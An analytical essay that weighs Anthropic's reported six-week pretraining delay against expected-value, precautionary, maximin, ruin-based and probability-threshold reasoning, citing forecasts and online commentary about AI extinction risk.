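Amodei published that essay on 30 November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in which he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve its alignment work and its security against theft of the model's weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to safety-related projects.

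Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project disagreed the next day. Lifland reports that the group's model estimates a median delay in dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research, so it may recover most of the lost time.

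If the delay is two and a half days, and its benefits and harms both shrink in proportion from the six-month example, the break-even probability stays at 0.06 per cent, but the delay does much less good. At a 1 per cent risk of extinction, it saves about 110,000 expected lives and loses about 7,000. If medical advances came a full six weeks later while dangerous capabilities came only two and a half days later, the delay would lose about 115,000 lives and the break-even probability would rise to about 1 per cent. That seems unlikely, since the same models would presumably bring both. The calculation also leaves out any good that Anthropic's staff do with the time. Better protection against theft could be worth more than the days gained, and it would be useful even if superintelligence never came.

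Expected value is most helpful here for comparing the delay with other measures. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for a future law would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Someone who thinks time reduces the risk should therefore care more about the waiting period than about the six weeks that made the headlines.

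The weak precautionary principle supports the delay, because the threat is plausible and the delay sacrifices little and is easy to reverse. The delay doesn't meet the strong form of the principle, since Anthropic hasn't promised to prove the model is safe before training begins in January. The strong form would also count against a delay that let a less careful rival take the lead. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates this risk with hypothetical numbers. If things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and a 60 per cent chance when anyone else does, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. Every company can tell itself the same thing, however, and a six-week delay is much less likely than a permanent stop to change who leads.

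Maximin gives no reason to prefer the delay, even though people associate the rule with caution. Extinction remains possible whether Anthropic starts in November or January, so the worst outcome is the same. Under maximin, a precaution counts only if it removes the worst case or makes it less bad, not if it merely makes it less likely. Sunstein's more flexible version does give a reason to delay, because the worst case is far worse than anything the company loses by waiting, and the delay keeps open the option of waiting longer if the new safety work goes badly.

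The argument from ruin implies that the delay is inadequate. Taleb and colleagues want decision-makers to remove ruin from the possible outcomes, and postponing a dangerous exposure by a few days doesn't do that. The delay helps only if the work done in that time lowers the risk of current and later models. Weitzman's theorem supports spending on protection against extreme outcomes, but once we put a finite value on extinction, Anthropic can't use the theorem to decide whether to spend six weeks or six years.

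The result of applying a probability threshold depends on whether we apply it to the whole risk or to the reduction in risk from an action. A 1 per cent risk of extinction is far above Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. But on the proportional assumption, a delay of two and a half days removes only about 0.14 per cent of that risk, which lowers the probability of extinction by about 1 in 73,000. Buffon would therefore take the danger seriously but ignore the delay. Both would count under Monton's threshold.

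Under a strict observable-threat rule, Anthropic would have started training in November, since Amodei says it had no incident of its own. The attack on Hugging Face had already shown what another company's models could do, so a rule that accepted indirect evidence could have justified the delay. Outsiders can't easily check how much of a delay it was. Another commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway.
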